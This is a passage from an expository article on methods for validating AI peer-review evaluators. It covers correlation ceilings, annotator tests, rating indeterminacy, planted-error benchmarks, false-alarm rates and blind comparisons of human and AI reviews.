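No evaluator can be expected to correlate more highly than this with the human averages. A fifth human reviewer would have a much lower expected correlation, √(0.327 × 0.663) = 0.47, because that reviewer's own score is also noisy. If the organiser instead holds out one of the existing reviewers, only about three others remain, and the expected correlation drops to 0.44. Huang and Zhou measured this held-out correlation directly and got 0.445.

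These figures depend heavily on which scores the organiser uses. An intraclass correlation of 0.327 matches the agreement Arbuzov and colleagues found in ICLR 2025's final scores. They found only 0.15 in the scores from before the discussion, and using that value lowers every figure.

| ICLR 2025 scores | Two single reviewers | One reviewer and the average of four others | Perfect evaluator and the average of four |
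|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Before discussion | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

An AI that correlated at 0.35 with the average would do worse than a human reviewer on the final scores but better than one on the initial scores. The initial scores are fairer to an AI that has read only the paper, because the discussion helps the held-out reviewer agree with the others. The organiser has to recalculate the AI's correlation using the initial scores, since it may change.

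Researchers sometimes divide an AI's correlation by the ceiling, a step called correction for attenuation. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score all 11,513 rated ICLR 2025 submissions from their abstracts. Its rank correlation with the human averages was 0.204, or 0.25 after dividing by the ceiling, which is a quarter of what was attainable. The correction also raises the human figure, to √0.327 = 0.57, so a corrected AI result still needs to be compared with a corrected human result.

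The correction does not make results from different samples comparable. On 232 papers that Huang and Zhou chose to cover the rating scale evenly, the same model reached 0.422, because very good and very bad papers are easier to rank. The ceiling was also higher, at 0.95, but the model still reached 44% of it, compared with 25% on the full set.

The "perfect" evaluator in this calculation is perfect only at predicting reviewers' judgments. If reviewers share a prestige bias, an evaluator has to reproduce that bias to reach the ceiling, and one that judged only the work would score lower.

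### The alternative annotator test

An organiser who finds a small gap between the AI's figure and the human one still needs to know whether it is due to chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the held-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. An annotator is anyone who labels or scores items, so a reviewer counts as one. The test needs at least three annotators who judge the same items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

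1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, work out whether the AI or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. With labels, this means matching more of them; with scores, it means being closer.
2. Count the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract a cost allowance from the annotator's share, because the AI is cheaper. The AI beats the annotator if its own share is higher than the remainder by more than chance would explain.
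4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators that the AI beats, and the AI passes if it is at least 0.5.

Suppose that on 100 papers a reviewer is closer to the others 38 times, the AI is closer 30 times, and they tie 32 times. Counting ties for both, the AI's share is 62% and the reviewer's is 70%. With a cost allowance of 20 points, the AI needs more than 50%, and it has 12 points more. But the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the 12-point margin could easily be due to chance, and the AI doesn't win. With 200 papers and the same shares, the standard error would be about 6 points and the AI would beat this reviewer.

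The AI would pass even though the reviewer was closer more often. Passing therefore means that the AI is good enough for its price, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good as a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost the most. That makes sense for labelling a large dataset, but it gives the AI the most leeway on tasks where an organisation wanted an expert. A conference that cares more about accuracy than cost could set the allowance to zero.

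Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompting methods. The models are now old, but their results on photographs of skin lesions are still useful for designing a test. All the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A conference that collects separate scores for clarity, soundness and novelty would benefit from testing an AI evaluator on each one separately.

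### AltRA-Test

Conferences can rarely use this test as it stands, because every paper has a different set of reviewers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that works without shared annotators or a record of who gave which score. It requires only three or more human scores per item.

The organiser draws a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and picks three human scores for each. These form an all-human panel, whose agreement the organiser measures with Krippendorff's alpha. Next, the organiser replaces one of the three scores on each item with the AI's score and measures the agreement again. If the AI picks up on the same qualities as the people, agreement should hardly fall, and it may rise. Repeating the procedure with hundreds of random samples shows how much the result depends on luck. The AI passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, any fall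 in agreement is smaller than a margin:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If the human panel's agreement is 0.6, for instance, the AI may lower it by up to 0.04.

Omar and colleagues chose the 10% figure using simulations in which they knew the right answers and could make the AI more or less accurate than the human reviewers. With 200 items, 98% of the AIs that were more accurate than the reviewers passed, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate AIs passed. The original test passed fewer of the more accurate AIs at the same false-positive rate.

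They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. With a standard prompt that told the models to reason before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. In 49 of those 71, adding the AI raised the panel's agreement. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews, while none passed at judging persuasiveness.

One dataset, a set of small images to classify, also had established correct answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people agree strongly, as they did on these images (alpha of 0.88). None of the datasets came from peer review, where agreement is far lower.

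### How low human agreement weakens the tests

AltRA-Test becomes easier to pass as human agreement falls, because the margin grows. A panel of three has three pairs of raters, and after the AI joins, it belongs to two of them. If the panel's agreement is roughly the average over its pairs, *R* is the agreement between people, and *a* is the agreement between the AI and a person, then the new panel's agreement is (*R* + 2*a*) / 3. With unlimited items, the AI passes if

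*a* > *R* − 0.15 × (1 − *R*)

| Agreement between people | Allowed fall in panel agreement | Agreement with people that the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | less than 0 |

In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an AI that answered at random never passed when agreement between people was above 0.1, but began to pass below it. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which excludes random models but not all weak ones. At exactly 0.2, an AI can still pass, given enough items, even if its agreement with people is less than half their agreement with each other. An organiser who wants a stricter test can replace the 10% with a smaller figure.

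ICLR 2025's initial scores are below the floor. Their correlation was 0.15, which is close enough to alpha for a rough comparison. At that level, even an evaluator that gave every paper the average score could pass. With numerical scores, putting such an evaluator on a panel of three halves the panel's agreement, a loss of 0.075, which is within the margin of 0.085. The final scores are above the floor, but only because the reviewers had conferred.

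The original test has a fixed allowance, so the 0.1 and 0.2 thresholds do not apply to it. Calderon and colleagues describe two opposing effects of low agreement among annotators. Inconsistent annotators make each comparison noisier, so the AI is less likely to win by a statistically significant margin. But poor annotators are also easier to beat, and a researcher could deliberately choose them to help an AI pass. They advise researchers to publish the human agreement alongside the result and, if agreement is low, to use more items and an allowance below 0.1.

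For numerical scores, reducing the cost allowance may not be enough. Because reviewers' scores are noisy, an evaluator that gives every paper the average score can be closer to the other reviewers than a real reviewer is. In mean squared distance, this happens whenever single reviewers correlate below 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.327, this evaluator is closer than the held-out reviewer to the average of three others on about 58% of papers. At a correlation of 0.15, the figure is about 66%. With enough papers, the evaluator would pass the original test even with no cost allowance.

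Something like this appears in one of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, in which experts scored AI-written summaries. Mistral-7B, a small model, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts but matched or beat the held-out expert on 62% of comparisons. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but matched or beat the expert on only 48%. Both models failed the test. Calderon and colleagues attribute the odd ranking partly to some scores being much more common than others, and offer a modified test for such cases. Also reporting the correlation and the result for a constant score would reveal the problem in any dataset.

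### Items with more than one defensible rating

The tests so far treat any difference between two raters' scores as disagreement. But a reviewer who gives a paper a 5 may think a 6 would be just as reasonable. If another reviewer thinks the same but gives it a 6, their scores differ even though they have the same opinion of the paper. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater considers more than one rating correct, for example because the instructions are vague or important context is missing.

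Most rating forms require a single answer, which loses information. If 60% of people label a comment toxic and 40% label it not toxic, the two groups may firmly disagree, or everyone may think both answers are reasonable and 60% happened to choose "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that the single answers aren't enough to distinguish these cases unless the form specifies what raters should do when several answers seem right. For example, the form could include a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable.

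Forcing a choice can also make the wrong AI judge look best. If people and an AI both consider certain comments toss-ups, but people tend to label toss-ups "not toxic" and the AI labels them "toxic", the AI will appear to disagree with people about those comments. Another AI could misjudge which comments are toss-ups and still match more of the answers because it tends to choose the same label as people when unsure.

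Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models. They compared the usual single answers with response sets, in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when judged by single answers and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first when judged by response sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. This was among the largest differences they found, so choosing a judge by single answers will often do less harm.

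Response sets also let the organisation decide how to handle items with more than one reasonable rating. A moderator may want to remove every comment that someone could reasonably call toxic, while a conference may want to give a paper with two defensible verdicts another review. Neither policy is possible if raters have already used their own rules to choose a single rating.

Many peer reviewers would probably accept more than one rating for the same paper, since most of ICLR's ratings in 2025 were a 5 or a 6. Past scores can't show how many of those reviewers would have accepted either number. A conference could find out by asking some reviewers to mark every rating they would defend, and it could have the AI do the same.

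Disagreement can also come from differences between groups of people. On a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed AltRA-Test against all the annotators together. When they ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, which the pooled result did not show.

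### What comparisons of scores have found

An AI can agree with human reviewers on one measure but not on another. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), a study of 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions, distinguishes between the AI's average score, how far its score is from the human score on each paper, and how it ranks the papers. An AI that gave every paper the average human score would match that average exactly and be fairly close to the human scores overall, but it would not rank the papers at all.

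One recent model has come closer to the average score of other reviewers than a human reviewer did. *Style over Substance?* (2026) held out one reviewer on each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, then compared the scores from that reviewer and three AI models with the average of the remaining reviewers' scores. The agreement score is 1 minus the distance from that average, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, the human reviewers 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791. On ICLR's scale of 0 to 10, Claude's ratings were typically about 1.2 points from the other reviewers' average, and the held-out human's about 1.7.

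The comparison is fair in that the AI and the human are compared with the same average. But measuring distance from an average favors cautious scores, so Claude's lead over the human reviewers would mean more if a constant score did worse than both. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), a constant score did better than the best of five models, which reviewed 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by several language-processing conferences. On a scale from 1 to 5, the best model was 0.70 points from the human average, while giving every paper a 2.5 produced an error of 0.64.

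Claude's scores did contain some information about which papers were better. *Style over Substance?* also compared the scores with ICLR's decisions using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Claude's AUROC was 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Hatzel and colleagues also report correlations. With the best of five prompts, GPT-5.4 reached 0.276, close to the 0.312 between human reviewers. Its average over all five prompts was 0.180. Both sides of the comparison have problems. For the AI, Hatzel and colleagues used whichever human review was closest to the AI's score, which would produce some correlation even if the AI's scores were random.

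The human figure of 0.312 combines 0.210 for accepted papers and 0.408 for rejected ones with equal weight. Few rejected papers had more than one review, so the 0.408 comes from only 26 papers, and its 95% range is about 0.02 to 0.69. The study doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 agrees with reviewers less than they agree with each other.

Results also vary greatly between models. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores for 50 ICLR papers correlated with the human averages at 0.62, and another's at −0.01. With only 50 papers, the true correlation for the first model could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, but sampling error alone can't explain so large a gap between the two. A conference considering a particular model therefore learns little about it from a general finding that AI agrees with reviewers.

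The most useful comparison would report the correlation for both a current model and a held-out reviewer, on a random sample of papers, using scores from before the discussion. None of these studies does this. Huang and Zhou come closest in design, and report 0.204 for the AI and 0.445 for a person. However, their model was small and old, it read only abstracts, and they used final scores.

#### Agreement with acceptance decisions

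Several studies compare AI scores with conference decisions. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested a system that gives manuscripts a first-pass score out of 100 to flag weak submissions for a closer look. Georgantas developed the system, but fixed the hypotheses and success criteria before comparing any score with an outcome. On 300 ICLR 2026 papers, the GPT-5.4-mini version had an AUROC of 0.82 and a correlation of 0.52 with the average human rating. On 100 of those papers, the version using the larger GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.60.

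The samples are too different to compare these correlations with the lower figure of 0.445 for a human reviewer at ICLR 2025. Georgantas deliberately included many papers from the extremes. Oral presentations made up a sixth of the sample but under 2% of ICLR 2026 submissions. Strong papers like these are easy to rank above rejected ones, so a held-out reviewer would probably have had a higher correlation on this sample too.

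The evidence is better for the system's intended use. ICLR had rejected 90% of the 59 papers with the lowest scores, compared with half of the whole sample. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, about 96% of the papers in that lowest group would be rejections, compared with 73% of all submissions. Most of the system's ability to identify rejected papers came from the underlying model. A one-paragraph prompt asking GPT-5.4 for a score reached an AUROC of 0.80. The full system's AUROC was 0.07 higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

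AI models seem to be worse at picking out the very best papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each score 300 ICLR 2026 papers on similar topics: 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers. All three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none clearly separated orals from posters. Each model's median score was the same for both, while the median human rating was 6.5 for orals and 5.33 for posters.

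This comparison favours the humans because ICLR could see their ratings when it chose the orals. Each human rating was also an average over several reviewers, while each AI gave a single score and never used the ends of the scale. A single human reviewer might not have separated the two groups either, because the 2021 NeurIPS committees rarely agreed on spotlights.

An AI that ranks papers reasonably well can still make poor decisions if its scores are too high. Huang and Zhou counted a score of 6 or more as an acceptance, for both GPT-4o-mini and the human averages. Across all the ICLR 2025 submissions, the model scored only 0.5% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6 as below 6 itself. Its kappa with the human verdicts was 0.004, barely above chance. When they raised the model's cutoff so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did, 59.5%, its kappa rose to 0.112,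 even though its ranking of the papers stayed the same. A single reviewer, judged against the average of the others, had a kappa of 0.341.

An organiser can't set the cutoff this way for a live conference, because the rejection rate isn't known until the reviews are in. The previous year's rate is the obvious substitute, if the AI has scored enough of that year's papers to show where its cutoff should be.

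## Testing an AI evaluator on flaws and criticisms that can be checked

Scoring an AI evaluator by its agreement with human reviewers penalizes it for finding problems they missed. Suppose 20 of 100 papers have a fatal flaw and 80 are sound. A committee finds the flaw in 6 of the 20 and accepts everything else, so it is right about 86 papers. An AI that finds the flaw in 16, including those 6, and accepts the rest is right about 96 papers but agrees with the committee on only 90. An AI that copied all the committee's decisions would agree on all 100 but be right about only 86.

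Showing that an AI is better than people requires a reference other than reviewers' scores. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) makes this argument about AI reviewers, which researchers have mostly tested on how well they imitate human reviews. It proposes testing them on errors inserted into papers. Other researchers have asked experts to check each criticism in a review, or to choose between a human and an AI review without knowing which is which.

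### Planting errors

A planted-error test is one kind of known-answer test. The tester introduces a known error into a paper, has the AI review the paper, and checks whether the review reports the error.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI reviewers on errors added to 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. All were preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI reviewers saw the original of each paper and three altered copies, each with four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. Zubeldia and colleagues graded the errors by how obvious they were.

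| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Slightly misquotes a value from the cited paper | Credits the cited paper with the wrong method | Reverses the cited paper's conclusion |
| Number | Second decimal place differs between abstract and body | Two digits swapped | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | Wrong operator | Units make no sense |
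| General | Typo | Methods and results don't match | Abstract contradicts the body |

An AI agent proposed each edit, and a program checked it before it went into the paper. Spreading twelve errors over three copies of a paper kept each copy closer to a real paper than putting all twelve in one copy would have. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357.

A reader must also be able to find the planted error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used contradictions between numbers, between statements, and between figures and the text, and checked that reviewers could detect them. Some were visible only in the figures, so an AI that read only the text could not have caught those.

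The tester then has to decide whether a review identified the error, which is harder than searching the review for the wrong number. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), five altered numbers in a paper's text contradicted the rest of the paper, and over 90% of AI reviews quoted at least one of them. But a review can repeat a wrong number in its summary without identifying it as an error. About 10% of reviews of the unaltered paper also contained one of the wrong values by coincidence.

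Zubeldia and colleagues gave each review, along with a record of the planted errors, to three AI judges from different companies and took the majority verdict. If the judges were split or unsure, one of them checked again using the full paper. All three agreed 93.5% of the time, which shows that the scoring was reliable but not that it was valid. To check validity, Zubeldia and colleagues compared the scoring with a human's on one paper, which is a weak check for a benchmark of thirty.

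### How many planted errors people find

The best-known human baselines come from the medical journal *BMJ*. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) took a paper the journal was about to publish, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to five groups of reviewers. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of such trials, the groups differed in whether reviewers signed their reports and whether they knew who the authors were. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses, with little difference between groups.

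Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) got a similar result in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* About 600 *BMJ* reviewers received papers that each had nine major errors and five minor ones. In the first paper, they found an average of 2.58 of the major errors, or 29%. Some reviewers then had training, but it had only a small effect. The averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

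The baseline may be lower still at machine-learning conferences. Dudík cites an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could identify certain flaws. The 95% confidence interval for one in 79 runs from almost zero to about 7%, so chance alone can't explain the gap between this result and the *BMJ* results. The flaws may have been harder to find, or the reviewers may have checked less carefully.

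These baselines are for single reviewers. If three reviewers each independently had a 29% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.71³ = 64%. Real reviewers tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, so the true figure for a group is probably lower. An AI that catches half the planted errors could beat a typical reviewer and still do worse than the group that normally reviews a paper.

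### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Zubeldia and colleagues tested three general-purpose models with two prompts. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of planted errors each model found in the astrophysics papers.

| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
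| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The margins of error are 6 to 9 points. Detailed instructions tripled Gemini's detection rate but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, which apparently checked most of these things without being told to.

Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, had the highest rate in astrophysics, 70.6%. It combines several models with tools that look up cited papers, check equations and run calculations. They fixed its design the day before the astrophysics papers came out, so they couldn't have tuned it to those papers. In machine learning, Skepthical found 76.7% of errors and GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 81.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

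Two smaller models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field. One had been trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews, which suggests that a model can learn to write like a reviewer without learning to check a paper for errors.

Performance also depends on the kind of flaw. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two statements in the text, but to find an omission, the reviewer has to know what a paper of that kind should contain.

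In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles that leading science and medical journals had published that year. Four AI models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. The *BMJ* reviewers' rates of 25% to 29% fall inside that range, but their papers and flaws were different. A fair comparison would give the same altered papers to people and AI. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) describes a recent comparison that used reports of clinical trials with planted errors. Li is otherwise sceptical of AI reviews but accepts that spotting errors is one of AI's strengths. However, Li thinks the exercise has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

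Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Some test collections use real errors instead. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) lists one with 91 errors from 83 papers, far fewer than the synthetic collections contain. A collection of real errors can also include only those that somebody has already found, which leaves out the ones that are hardest to detect.

An AI evaluator can also find an error without lowering its score much. In the *PaperAnchor* experiment, the five wrong numbers barely lowered the three AI reviewers' scores. For Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper, which was 3.8 to 4.8 points. For Claude Opus, it was about one point larger. A conference that shows area chairs the full review might benefit from such a reviewer's comments, but at one that sorts papers by score, the errors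 would hardly affect the ranking. It is therefore worth recording both whether the review reports the error and how far the score falls.

### False alarms

An evaluator could catch every planted error by objecting to every sentence. The detection rate should therefore be reported with a false-alarm rate, measured on papers without planted errors.

When serious errors are uncommon, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most of an AI evaluator's warnings false. Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain a serious error. The AI catches 6 of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 90, which is 9 papers. An area chair who trusted all 15 warnings would be wrong about 9 of the papers.

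Some models raise far more false alarms than that. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, whether published articles contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, did so for almost every one. When the researchers checked 30 of the articles, they found only two plausible cases and were unsure of both. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system that caught 71 errors might also have raised many baseless objections.

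Published papers, however, can't be assumed to be free of errors. Hamroun also had the four models review the original articles, and 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun treats this as a sign of low specificity, meaning that the models object to sound papers. But acceptance shows only that the editors judged a paper good enough to publish. The *BMJ* reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in the papers they reviewed, so some errors must survive review. Journals also routinely ask for major revisions to papers they later publish, and a new reviewer can often suggest more.

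The variation between models is harder to excuse. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another did so for all of them, so at least one model's standard must be wrong.

Preprints, which Zubeldia and colleagues used, also contain errors. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports the results of AI searches for counterexamples in mathematics preprints. Of 656 papers posted before August 2026, about 6% had an error that required reworking a central claim, and another 30% had one that was simple to fix. Of 137 papers from August and September, the shares were about 1.5% and 16%. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through an AI before posting them, which may explain some of the drop.

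There are two ways around this problem. The simpler one is to compare reviews of the altered paper with reviews of the original. Both copies contain any natural errors, so any difference between the two sets of reviews that exceeds the variation among repeated reviews of one copy must come from the planted error. The other way, which Zubeldia and colleagues used, is to check each objection to the original and count it as a false positive only if it is wrong. Most of the twelve systems they tested had false-positive rates below 10%, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of mistakes.

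That check may have helped Skepthical, because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were correct. An error in the module could therefore appear both in Skepthical's reviews and in the marking. An independent checker would remove this doubt.

### Experts checking each criticism

Planted errors show whether an evaluator finds a particular set of flaws, but most criticisms in a review concern other things, and planted errors don't show whether those criticisms are any good. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to judge reviews of papers in their own subfields. Over 469 hours, the scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, most from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. The human reviews came from the journals' first round of review, and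 the AI reviewers read the manuscripts as they stood before that round.

The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper. They then rated the significance of correct criticisms on three levels, the lowest for points that the reviewer should have left out. If a correct criticism was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. This order avoids giving credit for a well-argued objection to a problem that does not exist.

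The AI reviewers used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The other two models did not differ statistically from the top-rated human, and all three did better than the lowest-rated human on every criterion. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, so GPT-5.2's advantage did not come from accuracy. However, the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

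The human baseline is demanding because it takes the best of about three human reviews per paper after the ratings are in, which selects for luck as well as skill. But two features of the design favoured the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. They also wrote in a format that attached quotations to each point, which would have helped them on evidence.

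The limit matters because a shorter list of criticisms tends to have a higher success rate. A reviewer who makes five criticisms, four of them good, has a success rate of 80%. One who makes twelve, seven of them good, has a rate of only 58% but provides three more good criticisms. The gap between GPT-5.2 and people looks smaller when whole reviews are compared. CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) reports on the project's web page that GPT-5.2's full review matched or exceeded the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers.

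The expert ratings are most useful for criticisms that agreement tests cannot assess. About 26% of the issues that the AI reviewers raised did not appear in any human review. A test based on similarity to human reviews would count these as mistakes or ignore them, but an expert can judge whether each one is a real problem that the human reviewers missed. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a given human review, about the same as another human reviewer (25.8%). The AI reviewers were much more similar to each other, which limits what a panel of them can add.

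Kim and colleagues also found 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share. Three of them produced most of the incorrect criticisms:

- The AI reviewers did not know the conventions of a subfield, and objected to methods that specialists accept.
- They lost track of material in long papers and supplementary files. Some submissions came with over a hundred supplementary files.
- They were too critical of minor issues and presented them as serious ones.

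Better handling of long documents might fix the second of these weaknesses, and an editor can discount exaggerated complaints, but only someone who knows the subfield will recognise the first. A general reader of the review might find such an objection convincing.

Rating the criticisms in a review does not show what the review missed. A reviewer who made one excellent point and missed a fatal flaw would get a perfect score. Planted errors test whether a reviewer misses known flaws, so the two tests work best together. The ratings are also human judgments and contain some noise, though checking whether a stated problem exists in a paper is a narrower task for a specialist than scoring the paper out of ten is for a reviewer.

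### Comparing whole reviews blind

King and Worthington asked which of two complete reviews was better. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before authors submit them to a journal. They used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

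Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions: with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each pair of reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. This rule guards against the position preferences that Norman and colleagues found in AI judges.

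GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice depended on the order in which the reviews were shown. Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews came from an AI, each judged ten pairs. They chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the 95% range for the editors' preference would be about 70% to 95%. The real uncertainty is larger because there were only three editors.

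An AI judge may favour AI text. Using a judge from a different company doesn't fully remove this risk because, as Li notes, AI models tend to think alike. A near-perfect record can also come from a judge with a fixed preference, like the evaluator in the first section that gave every paper a 5. King and Worthington tested for such a preference by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage after this change, and also among reviews of similar length. A preference for AI prose or for longer reviews is therefore an unlikely explanation, but Claude and GPT-5.5 could still share a mistaken standard for what a good review contains.

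The editors provide some protection against that, but *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they had not read the manuscripts. A false criticism can look as convincing as a true one to someone who hasn't seen the paper. GPT-5.5's main ranking also used only the two reviews. In a later check it received the full manuscript too and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

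The best answer to the objection about unread manuscripts is an audit that compared the reviews' claims with the papers. The papers contradicted 57 of the 1,039 assessed claims (5.5%) from AI reviews written without tools and 152 of the 956 (15.9%) from human reviews. The audit did not count claims as errors if the manuscript could neither confirm nor contradict them, so a reviewer who made vague or speculative points would have had fewer errors counted. A low error rate also doesn't show that the claims were worth making.

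Erz (2026) lists further objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. An AI generated the areas in which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and nobody checked them against ones people would have chosen. The papers were mostly quantitative, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Erz nevertheless credits King and Worthington with many robustness checks and agrees that AI is excellent at reviewing papers. The editors' possible lack of expertise seems the most important objection, because only someone who knows a subfield's conventions can recognise a criticism that ignores them.

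Authors know their own papers well enough to judge reviews of them, but they have reasons to prefer a review that asks for less work. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors surveyed at AAAI-26 preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, so authors don't always prefer human reviews.

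King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026 that also point in opposite directions. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which were which. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. These results could both be right, because a review can be clear, accurate and well organised, and so rate highly on most criteria, while covering fewer issues than human reviewers do.

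King and Worthington's result is strong evidence that a recent model can write feedback that knowledgeable readers prefer to feedback from well-paid experts, with fewer claims that the reviewed paper contradicts. It is weaker evidence that the model can decide which papers to publish, because RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help authors improve their papers and not to concentrate on whether a paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington did not measure whether following the AI's advice improved papers, or whether the AI would have chosen the right ones to publish.

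### Significance and novelty

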